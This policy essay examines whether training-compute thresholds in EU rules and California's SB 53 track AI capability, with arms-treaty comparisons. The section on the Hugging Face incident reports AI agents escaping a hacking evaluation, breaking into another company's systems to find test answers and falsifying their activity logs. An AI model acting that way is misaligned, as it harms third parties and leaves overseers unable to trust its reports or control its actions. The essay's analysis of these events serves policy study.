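According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training gives a model a broad base of information. The resulting model can continue almost any passage of text but is unreliable at following instructions or working through a long problem. Post-training improves both skills by fine-tuning the model on good answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for some outputs and penalises it for others.

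Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model generates several attempts at a problem, called rollouts, each of which may run to thousands of tokens. A program checks the answers, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model gets better at breaking problems into steps and detecting its own mistakes. Each rollout token takes a little more compute than a pre-training token because the model has to generate it before training on it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8N operations per rollout token and 6N per pre-training token, where N is the number of parameters.

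The essay's main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a 2024 reasoning model set to think for a long time. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The essay estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that spending the same amount on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. It acknowledges some guesswork, because OpenAI had not disclosed the compute or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. The other example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

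The EU and American rules count the compute used for reasoning training, but they treat each operation as equal in value to one spent on pre-training. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 10% for reasoning. The total is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, even if the model has improved as much as o1-high did over GPT-4o.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis from January 2026, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the GPT-4o base model, and that post-training alone drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI focused on post-training because the returns were better, but could not yet scale it up to the size of GPT-4.5's training run. This helps explain why GPT-5 needed less training compute than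 GPT-4.5.

### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning now?

In 2025, researchers at DeepMind and Epoch estimated that the compute used to train reasoning through reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. They thought it could soon make up most of the training compute in frontier models. That pace can't last long, because once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The figures available in 2026 vary enormously.

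The highest figures come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training. For the later Composer 2.5, built on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page reports that 85% of the compute went into Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning, without separating the two. Cursor started from a base that another company had trained, so its split may not be typical of a laboratory that trains from scratch.

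*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU hours used at every stage of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The base of the 32-billion-parameter model took 1.12 million GPU hours. The post-training specific to its reasoning version, mostly reinforcement learning, took about 97,000, or 8% of the combined time. Across the two sizes of Olmo 3, reinforcement learning added 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning tests, compared with the stage before it.

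Measured in FLOP, the share is far smaller. The reasoning model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens during reinforcement learning, and at 8N per token that comes to

8 × (32 × 10^9) × (18.7 × 10^9) ≈ 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

The base model's GPU hours correspond to roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed. Reinforcement learning therefore accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the operations, although it took 8% of the chip time. The calculation leaves out any rollouts that the developers discarded before training, but these are unlikely to explain the thirtyfold difference between the two shares. The main reason for the difference is that generating text uses the chips inefficiently. Rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips that updated the model sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for the next batch. Reasoning training therefore makes up a much smaller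 share of the operations a law would count than of a developer's electricity bill.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) offers some evidence on how best to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because reinforcement learning helps only once the base model is strong enough. The pattern did not hold well in the larger models, where extra reinforcement learning barely changed the chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts. These experiments were all at a tiny scale, and none of the 2026 figures comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

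### Help from other models

A program can check a sum but not the quality of an essay or a legal argument. For these, developers train a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. A better reward model makes this training more effective. According to the 2025 essay, OpenAI's researchers gave a reward model and a "universal verifier" much of the credit for their gold-medal result at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Building a reward model can be expensive because a laboratory may first generate and score millions of answers.

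Models also write training data. Microsoft's phi-4, from 2024, learned largely from text that GPT-4o had produced. Generating that text took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, which the essay calls a relatively extreme case. Moonshot used models to build whole practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues report 4.9 million GPU hours of data generation on a government supercomputer. Its chips differ too much from those used for training to compare the hours directly, but the estimated carbon emissions are similar, at 675 tonnes for generating the data and 647 for all the final training runs.

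Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The outputs may be text or the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which are more informative because they show how plausible each alternative was. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Companies distil mostly because small models are faster and cheaper to serve. Meta made the smaller Llama 4 models by distilling a larger one called Behemoth.

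The teacher model can belong to another company. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. The paper's main finding is that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to earlier experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other work. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs may account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

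A company that learns from a leader's papers or models can skip some of this exploration, so we would expect companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu are right not to conclude much from three companies.

### Thinking time and tools

A model's capability also depends on inference compute, the computing power spent running it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so at two operations per parameter it needs about 7 × 10^14 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Generating a thousand such attempts and keeping the best one would take less than a millionth of the compute used to train it.

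Part of o1-high's improvement over GPT-4o came from this extra thinking, so the essay's comparison overstates what the training alone achieved. Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference* that longer thinking matters more than the reinforcement learning that made it useful. If so, users must pay for many of the new abilities each time they use them, which would at least limit how many people could afford to misuse them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that new and harder tasks need a lot of inference compute, but replies that the cost of any fixed capability falls fast. If that is right, high costs would limit misuse only temporarily.

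The legal line here is rather arbitrary from an engineering standpoint. Morrison and colleagues point out that producing rollouts is functionally the same as serving a model to customers. Compute used to generate a token counts towards the threshold if the developer then trains on the token, but not if a customer reads it. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written soon after the SB 1047 veto, judged that the bill would probably not have covered the first o1 models. The bill was intended to target the next generation of frontier models.

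Tools add capability after training too. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files, commands and other software, which makes it much better at programming without changing its parameters. OpenAI's o3 also scored significantly higher with tools than without.

Developers can also combine several models. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a system of six openly available models that read and improve on each other's answers. The system beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of which answers people would prefer, although each of the six models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. This result is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, but a regulator would still have to decide whose compute to count when a capability comes from combining models.

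### What do the rules count?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed answer. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Under the guidelines, a provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but a list of exceptions excludes much of it.

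According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from later changes to the model. Its definition doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, and a plain reading leaves out the compute used for them. For Executive Order 14110, the table follows work from DeepMind and Epoch, which describes the order's method as adding pre-training and post-training compute.

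| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California SB 53 | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training a reward model | No | Not mentioned | No |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | No |
| Training a teacher model | No | Not mentioned | No |
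| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No | Not mentioned | No |
| Running the model for users, with or without tools | No | No | No |

The European Commission leaves out public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell from other public data. It gives no reason for leaving out teacher models, though a count that included them would be hard to apply, as the example below shows. Providers' estimates also need only be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used slightly more than 10^25.

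The guidelines also say that, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original poses systemic risk. If the original poses systemic risk and the modification exceeds the cutoff, the Commission presumes that the modified model poses systemic risk too.

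In 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications might reach a third of the original model's compute. Composer 2.5 far exceeds that. If 85% of its compute came from Cursor and 15% from the original model, Cursor added 5.7 times the original model's compute. The guidelines also count the compute behind any weights that a developer builds on. With that split, Composer 2.5 would exceed 10^25 FLOP if the Kimi base took more than 1.5 × 10^24, less than half of what DeepSeek-V3 used. If Composer counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor would have a provider's duties, and probably the heavier ones for systemic risk.

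The one-third rule can miss modifications that change a model significantly. The Commission chose the cutoff because it expected a modification using a third of the original model's training compute to have that effect. But R1-Zero changed dramatically from its base model with about a fifth, and o1 probably did with less than a tenth. The rule wouldn't have applied to either, since each company was building on its own model, but an outside company that did the same to a downloaded model would fall below the cutoff.

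The Commission can revise these counting rules as experience requires. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a new compute threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to set one.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then trains a student on its outputs with 5 × 10^24. To calculate the cost of the outputs, let the teacher have 500 billion parameters in use and the student 100 billion. The student then processes about 8.3 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^11 × 8.3 × 10^12 ≈ 5 × 10^24. If it goes through the same material four times, the teacher has to supply about 2.1 trillion tokens, at a cost of

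2 × (500 × 10^9) × (2.1 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the company keeps only the best tenth of the teacher model's output, as in the Commission's illustration, generating the same amount of training data takes ten times as much compute.

| Rule | What enters the total | Total (FLOP) | Threshold | Above it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, teacher's text is public | Student's training | 5.0 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No |
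| EU, text is private, all of it used | Student's training and the text | 7.1 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No |
| EU, text is private, a tenth of it used | Student's training and all the text, including discards | 2.6 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Student's training | 5.0 × 10^24 | 10^26 | No |
| Executive Order 14110 | Student's training | 5.0 × 10^24 | 10^26 | No |
| No legal rule: everything, including the teacher | Teacher's training, the text and the student's training | 2.1–2.3 × 10^26 | – | – |

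Under the American rules, the student's counted compute is a twentieth of the threshold, however much it has learned from the teacher. Even if a court decided that SB 53 also covered the compute used to generate the text, the highest total would be about a quarter of the threshold. In the EU, the total depends on how much text the company discards and whether the text is public. Discarding weak samples probably makes the student more capable, but publishing the text doesn't make it less capable.

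The rules that apply also depend on who owns the teacher. The teacher is above every threshold in the table, so if one company made both models, California already treats that company as a frontier developer, though the student is not itself a frontier model. The EU might treat the two as one model. The guidelines describe a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The student would then inherit the teacher's classification, whatever its own compute total. Harned adds that officials could classify the student by its benchmark results.

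If the student's developer bought the teacher's outputs from another company, it probably doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has, so it would struggle to estimate the compute used to generate the text to within 30%, or at all.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would close this gap, but it would overstate the capability of weak students as badly as the present rules can understate that of strong ones. Every student would start at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, even one that was small enough to run on a phone and had learned only a fraction of the teacher's abilities. Neither way of counting would do much to strengthen a treaty ceiling, because a limit on new training runs would leave existing teachers in place, and laboratories could keep training students from them with a small fraction of the compute.

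## What happened when California's compute threshold met real incidents?

California's legislature passed two bills on frontier AI in two years, both with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. In July 2026, almost seven months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. SB 53 had not required OpenAI to tell the state. The law's short list of reportable incidents explains this better than the compute threshold, which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has blamed, although the threshold may have been a second obstacle.

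### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 targeted models that took more than 10^26 operations and, as *California takes another crack at regulating AI* notes, more than $100 million to train. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, developers would have had to write safety protocols before training and be able to shut their models down. They would also have had to assess each model's risks, subject to outside audit, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics objected to new liability for harms and to a rule that cloud companies check who their customers are.

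Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that this "could give the public a false sense of security". He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

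Events have supported the warning, since Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models trained using fewer than 10^26 operations. But SB 53 did little to address it. In July 2025, the bill still let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). By September, legislators had removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. They had also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and raised the minimum revenue for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

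Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for relying on scale, then signed SB 53, which relies on it just as much and is harder to update than SB 1047 would have been. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* directed the state's Government Operations Agency to redefine which models the law covered, and kept the original definition only until the agency acted. Under SB 53, officials can recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can adopt it.

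The two bills differ most in what they require of developers. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie report on how to implement the law, describes its purpose as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. By that standard, the law fails significantly when nobody has to report a serious incident.

### The Hugging Face incident

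Hugging Face runs a popular online repository of AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how good they were at hacking. They got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself before OpenAI traced it to the test.

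METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, later investigated the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they found about 700 AI agents took part and that agents falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators could examine only an 18-day period that began weeks after OpenAI had noticed irregular activity, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded.

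Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to another incident, which had involved a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents either.

A mandatory report might not have told the public much. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, reports of critical safety incidents go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. But officials would have learned of the attack from a filing they could follow up, without depending on what OpenAI chose to publish.

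### Why did OpenAI not have to report it?

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He seems to have meant the seriousness of the incident rather than the threshold of 10^26 operations. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and neither Snow nor the office mentioned compute in these statements.

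SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
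- A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and no account puts the damage near a billion dollars. That rules out the first three, regardless of how much compute OpenAI had used to train the models.

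The fourth is a closer call, since the agents had falsified logs. The law excludes deception only in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a regulator could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply. KQED reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The harder requirement would have been to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the law doesn't specify how to measure that.

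The compute threshold could still have mattered, because all four kinds of incident involve a frontier model, which by definition took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train either model. SemiAnalysis reported in January that the GPT-5 series started from the GPT-4o base model, so the total for GPT-5.6 Sol could conceivably be below 10^26, but this is a guess.

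McCandlish is more definite, saying in the December statement, as reported by IT之家, that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. McCandlish attributes this explanation to the state's own review of its AI laws, which Newsom released in November. Anthropic has no figures of its own to support the explanation, and McCandlish acknowledges that the company cannot see other developers' training data.

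One way to compare the explanations is to change one part of SB 53 at a time and ask whether OpenAI would then have had to report the attack.

| Change to SB 53 | Would OpenAI have had to report? |
|---|---|
| Lower the compute threshold to 10^25 | Probably not. The attack would still have had to fit one of the four kinds of incident |
| Remove the exclusion for evaluations | Only if the falsified logs showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
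| Add break-ins at other companies to the list of incidents | Yes, if at least one of the models took more than 10^26 operations |
| Lower the threshold and add break-ins | Almost certainly |

A longer list of incidents was therefore probably necessary and may have been enough by itself, whereas lowering the compute threshold probably would not have been.

SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold but defined a safety incident much more broadly. A model acting without a user's request could count as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, the models were above 10^26, and something other than the compute threshold kept the attack outside SB 53. But Wiener gave no compute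 figure, and he was defending a vetoed bill while running for Congress.

### Does the law cover anyone?

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the legislature passed the bill, and that it was still unclear whether anyone was complying. Mission Local takes her to mean thresholds for the level of threat. She could also have meant compute thresholds, in which case the legislature had set a threshold that no existing model reached, which is what Sara Hooker criticised in Biden's executive order.

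Some companies are probably covered by now. McCandlish said that most of this year's Claude models fell below 10^26, which suggests that some did not. A single model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer. But the state has no independent way to confirm this. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still listed which companies the law should cover among the choices California has to make.

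Even for a company that is clearly covered, compute is totaled separately for each model. If a laboratory with one very large model had an incident with a smaller, more efficient one, that incident would not be reportable on a strict reading of the definitions. McCandlish's argument is strongest here, regardless of what happened in July.

### What OpenAI and the state proposed

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. On August 21, 2026, it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. These would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements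 throughout development.

OpenAI's amendment is further evidence that the list of incidents was the main problem. OpenAI knows how much compute it used, and neither The Next Web nor Fortune reports that it asked for a lower threshold. If its models had been below 10^26, the amendment would not have covered a repeat of the attack unless legislators also changed the definition of a frontier model. However, OpenAI may have preferred an amendment that left some of its models out.

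The request also shows that SB 53 makes little use of one of compute's advantages, that a law based on it can apply to a model before anyone has used the model. SB 53 does apply that early, and requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But its list of incidents did not include a model breaking into another company during testing.

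*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune, quotes a less generous interpretation of OpenAI's request. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, argues that monitoring during development would cost smaller rivals more than they could easily absorb and create a "moat" around established firms, though he also thinks the protections may be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules a year earlier, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

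Newsom responded to the incidents on September 18 with an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order gave state agencies until November 16 to make recommendations on independent verification, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The Government Operations Agency prepared the review with advice from four outside experts, and Newsom released it on November 18.

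*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Companies would also have to report more kinds of safety incidents.

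According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters article, developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, since auditors have a reason to stay on good terms with laboratories that choose them. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research, which a threshold on training a single model does not cover.

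These recommendations mostly support the explanation based on the list of incidents. Both the governor's office and CalMatters include wider incident reporting among the main proposals, and neither lists a lower compute threshold. That doesn't contradict McCandlish's account of the review, because the review could have criticised reliance on 10^26 and still recommended changes elsewhere. The governor's office also says that "all AI companies" would have to follow the baseline standards. If officials mean this literally, coverage would no longer depend on compute, but the phrase may just be loose wording in a press release.

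Although OpenAI had no duty to report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in the same week as the review, seeking to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit can address harm that has become public, but it is a poor substitute for early notice.

### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10^25. McCandlish argues that progress could speed up as AI systems do more of the research into better algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. A law that covers only runs above 10^26 would then miss capable models. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

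Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its models than of most other developers'. This makes the proposal more credible, though Anthropic still has a stake in the outcome. If Anthropic is a large frontier developer, it already has to publish a safety framework, and the lower threshold would mostly require it to report on more models.

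David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP he associates with leading models, so it would apply rules meant for the most advanced systems to less capable ones. He also argued that smaller developers would find the costs harder to bear than well-funded laboratories would.

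Anthropic's figures, which McCandlish published four days later, undermine the first objection. Some Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold, and a few might fall below it. Sacks may still be right about the very largest models.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also support lowering the threshold. With an eight-month halving time, a threshold would now have to be about 4 × 10^24 to cover the capability that 10^26 represented in October 2023, so 10^25 would still be too high. Even a threshold of 4 × 10^24 would need another tenfold cut by early 2029 to keep pace. But this calculation gives only limited support for a cut, because a law aimed at frontier models has no obvious reason to keep tracking what counted as a very capable model in 2023. Anthropic's stronger argument is that the present threshold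 misses models at today's frontier.

Sacks's second objection depends on what developers above the threshold have to do. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. But under SB 53 as it stands, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would only have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical incidents. A small company that fine-tunes a downloaded model would usually have no obligations, because the law covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24, would remain below the lower threshold too. Anthropic's proposal, at least as IT之家 reports it, covers only large developers.

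The objection would be stronger if lawmakers lowered the threshold and increased the duties at the same time. Independent testing throughout development costs far more than a transparency report. OpenAI says its tighter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a start-up would have less money to spend on security. A revenue test would protect start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

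California may soon have to make this choice. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature from January to put the review's recommendations into law, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises as SB 53 with a threshold of 10^25, evaluators placed inside the companies and real enforcement. The bill also revises the rules on critical safety incidents. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, expects it to meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories. Congress could still override parts of it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan federal draft that would suspend for three years state laws specifically regulating AI model development.

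## What went wrong when arms treaties limited what was easy to count?

California's legislature can amend SB 53 by an ordinary vote. A treaty is harder to repair, because every party has to accept the change, including any party that benefits from the flaw. Arms negotiators have faced this problem for a century. They limited warships by weight, nuclear missiles by the number of launchers, and nuclear tests by an explosive yield that seismologists had to estimate from thousands of kilometres away. Each time, the quantity they could measure diverged from the military power they cared about, and the parties took between eight and nineteen years to close even part of the gap.

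### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in a battleship race that none of them could comfortably afford. Voters were tired of military spending, and according to a history published by the U.S. Navy, several governments expected a conference to help them in elections. The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. Its military aim, according to Hone (1979) in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, was to leave each navy just enough force to defend itself, while making an offensive victory so uncertain that nobody would risk war.

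No formula turns guns, armour, speed and training into a single number for fighting power, so the negotiators mainly used tonnage. A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight, and a heavier ship can generally carry bigger guns and thicker armour. The treaty's text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these limits:

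| Type of ship | Heaviest ship allowed | Largest gun | Total for each navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | 525,000 tons for the US and Britain; 315,000 for Japan; 175,000 for France and Italy |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two ships | 8 inches | 135,000 tons for the US and Britain; 81,000 for Japan; 60,000 for France and Italy |
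| All other warships, including cruisers | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | None |

A warship gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the treaty defined a "standard displacement" as the weight of the ship fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition, food and drinking water but without fuel or spare water for the boilers. A ship could therefore carry more fuel for a longer range without adding to its legal weight. Like the European Commission's list of which compute counts, the definition settled a real ambiguity and also showed designers which weight did not count toward the limit.

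The United States also exploited a clause that let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to existing ships. The US Navy used it to justify about 36,000 tons each for the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, which it was converting from unfinished battlecruisers. Navies also reported their own tonnage, and the treaty provided for no inspections. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were officially about 10,000 tons but weighed more than 11,000.

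But the treaty's biggest problem involved ships that obeyed it. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the negotiators had also tried to cap the total tonnage of smaller warships, but gave up when the argument became too heated. They kept only the limits on individual ships, which they based on the Hawkins class, a group of unusually large British cruisers. Navies soon began building cruisers right up to those limits, which became the standard specification. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) complained that the conference had created "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although the First World War had given European navies no reason to want one.

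Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on arms control, reports that the treaty's three largest navies gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. Competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines, whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit. The blog argues that this shift made the ten-year "holiday" from building battleships a fiction, which goes too far, because the holiday was mostly real and battleships were the most expensive ships afloat.

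The parties found this hard to fix because they wanted different cruisers. At talks in Geneva in 1927, the United States proposed a limit of around 250,000 tons, which matched its own building plans. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade and could only afford that many if most were small. It proposed dividing cruisers into heavy and light classes, with light ones limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. Even then, Britain would have needed at least twice the tonnage the United States had proposed (Naval Gazing, 2019), and the talks failed.

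The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited submarines, in most cases to 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). It also divided cruisers by gun size and capped the tonnage of each class. Japan responded with the Mogami class, whose fifteen 6.1-inch guns made it a light cruiser. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced those guns with ten 8-inch ones. Other navies had already counted the ships as light cruisers by then. Similarly, an AI model can gain abilities from tools after its developer has added up the training compute.

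The drafters knew that technology would change, so Article XXI of the 1922 treaty called for a conference on technical developments about eight years after the treaty took effect. That was a reasonable interval for ships, which take years to build. But if the compute needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months, it would fall about 4,000-fold in eight years.

### SALT I and its successors

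Half a century later, American and Soviet negotiators wanted to limit the nuclear warheads that each side could land on the other, but they could count only launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. A satellite can photograph a silo, but it can't show how many warheads are on the missile inside.

The two governments signed the Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in May 1972. It barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after July 1, and from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones (*1972 SALT I*, 1972). It limited submarine launchers to those already operating or under construction, plus replacements for older missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement did not address bombers or the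 number of warheads.

The Soviet Union was pulling ahead in launchers. Russian Life (2007) reports that the Soviet force grew from around 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles to around 1,500 during the talks, while the United States had stayed at 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines since 1967. But the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets.

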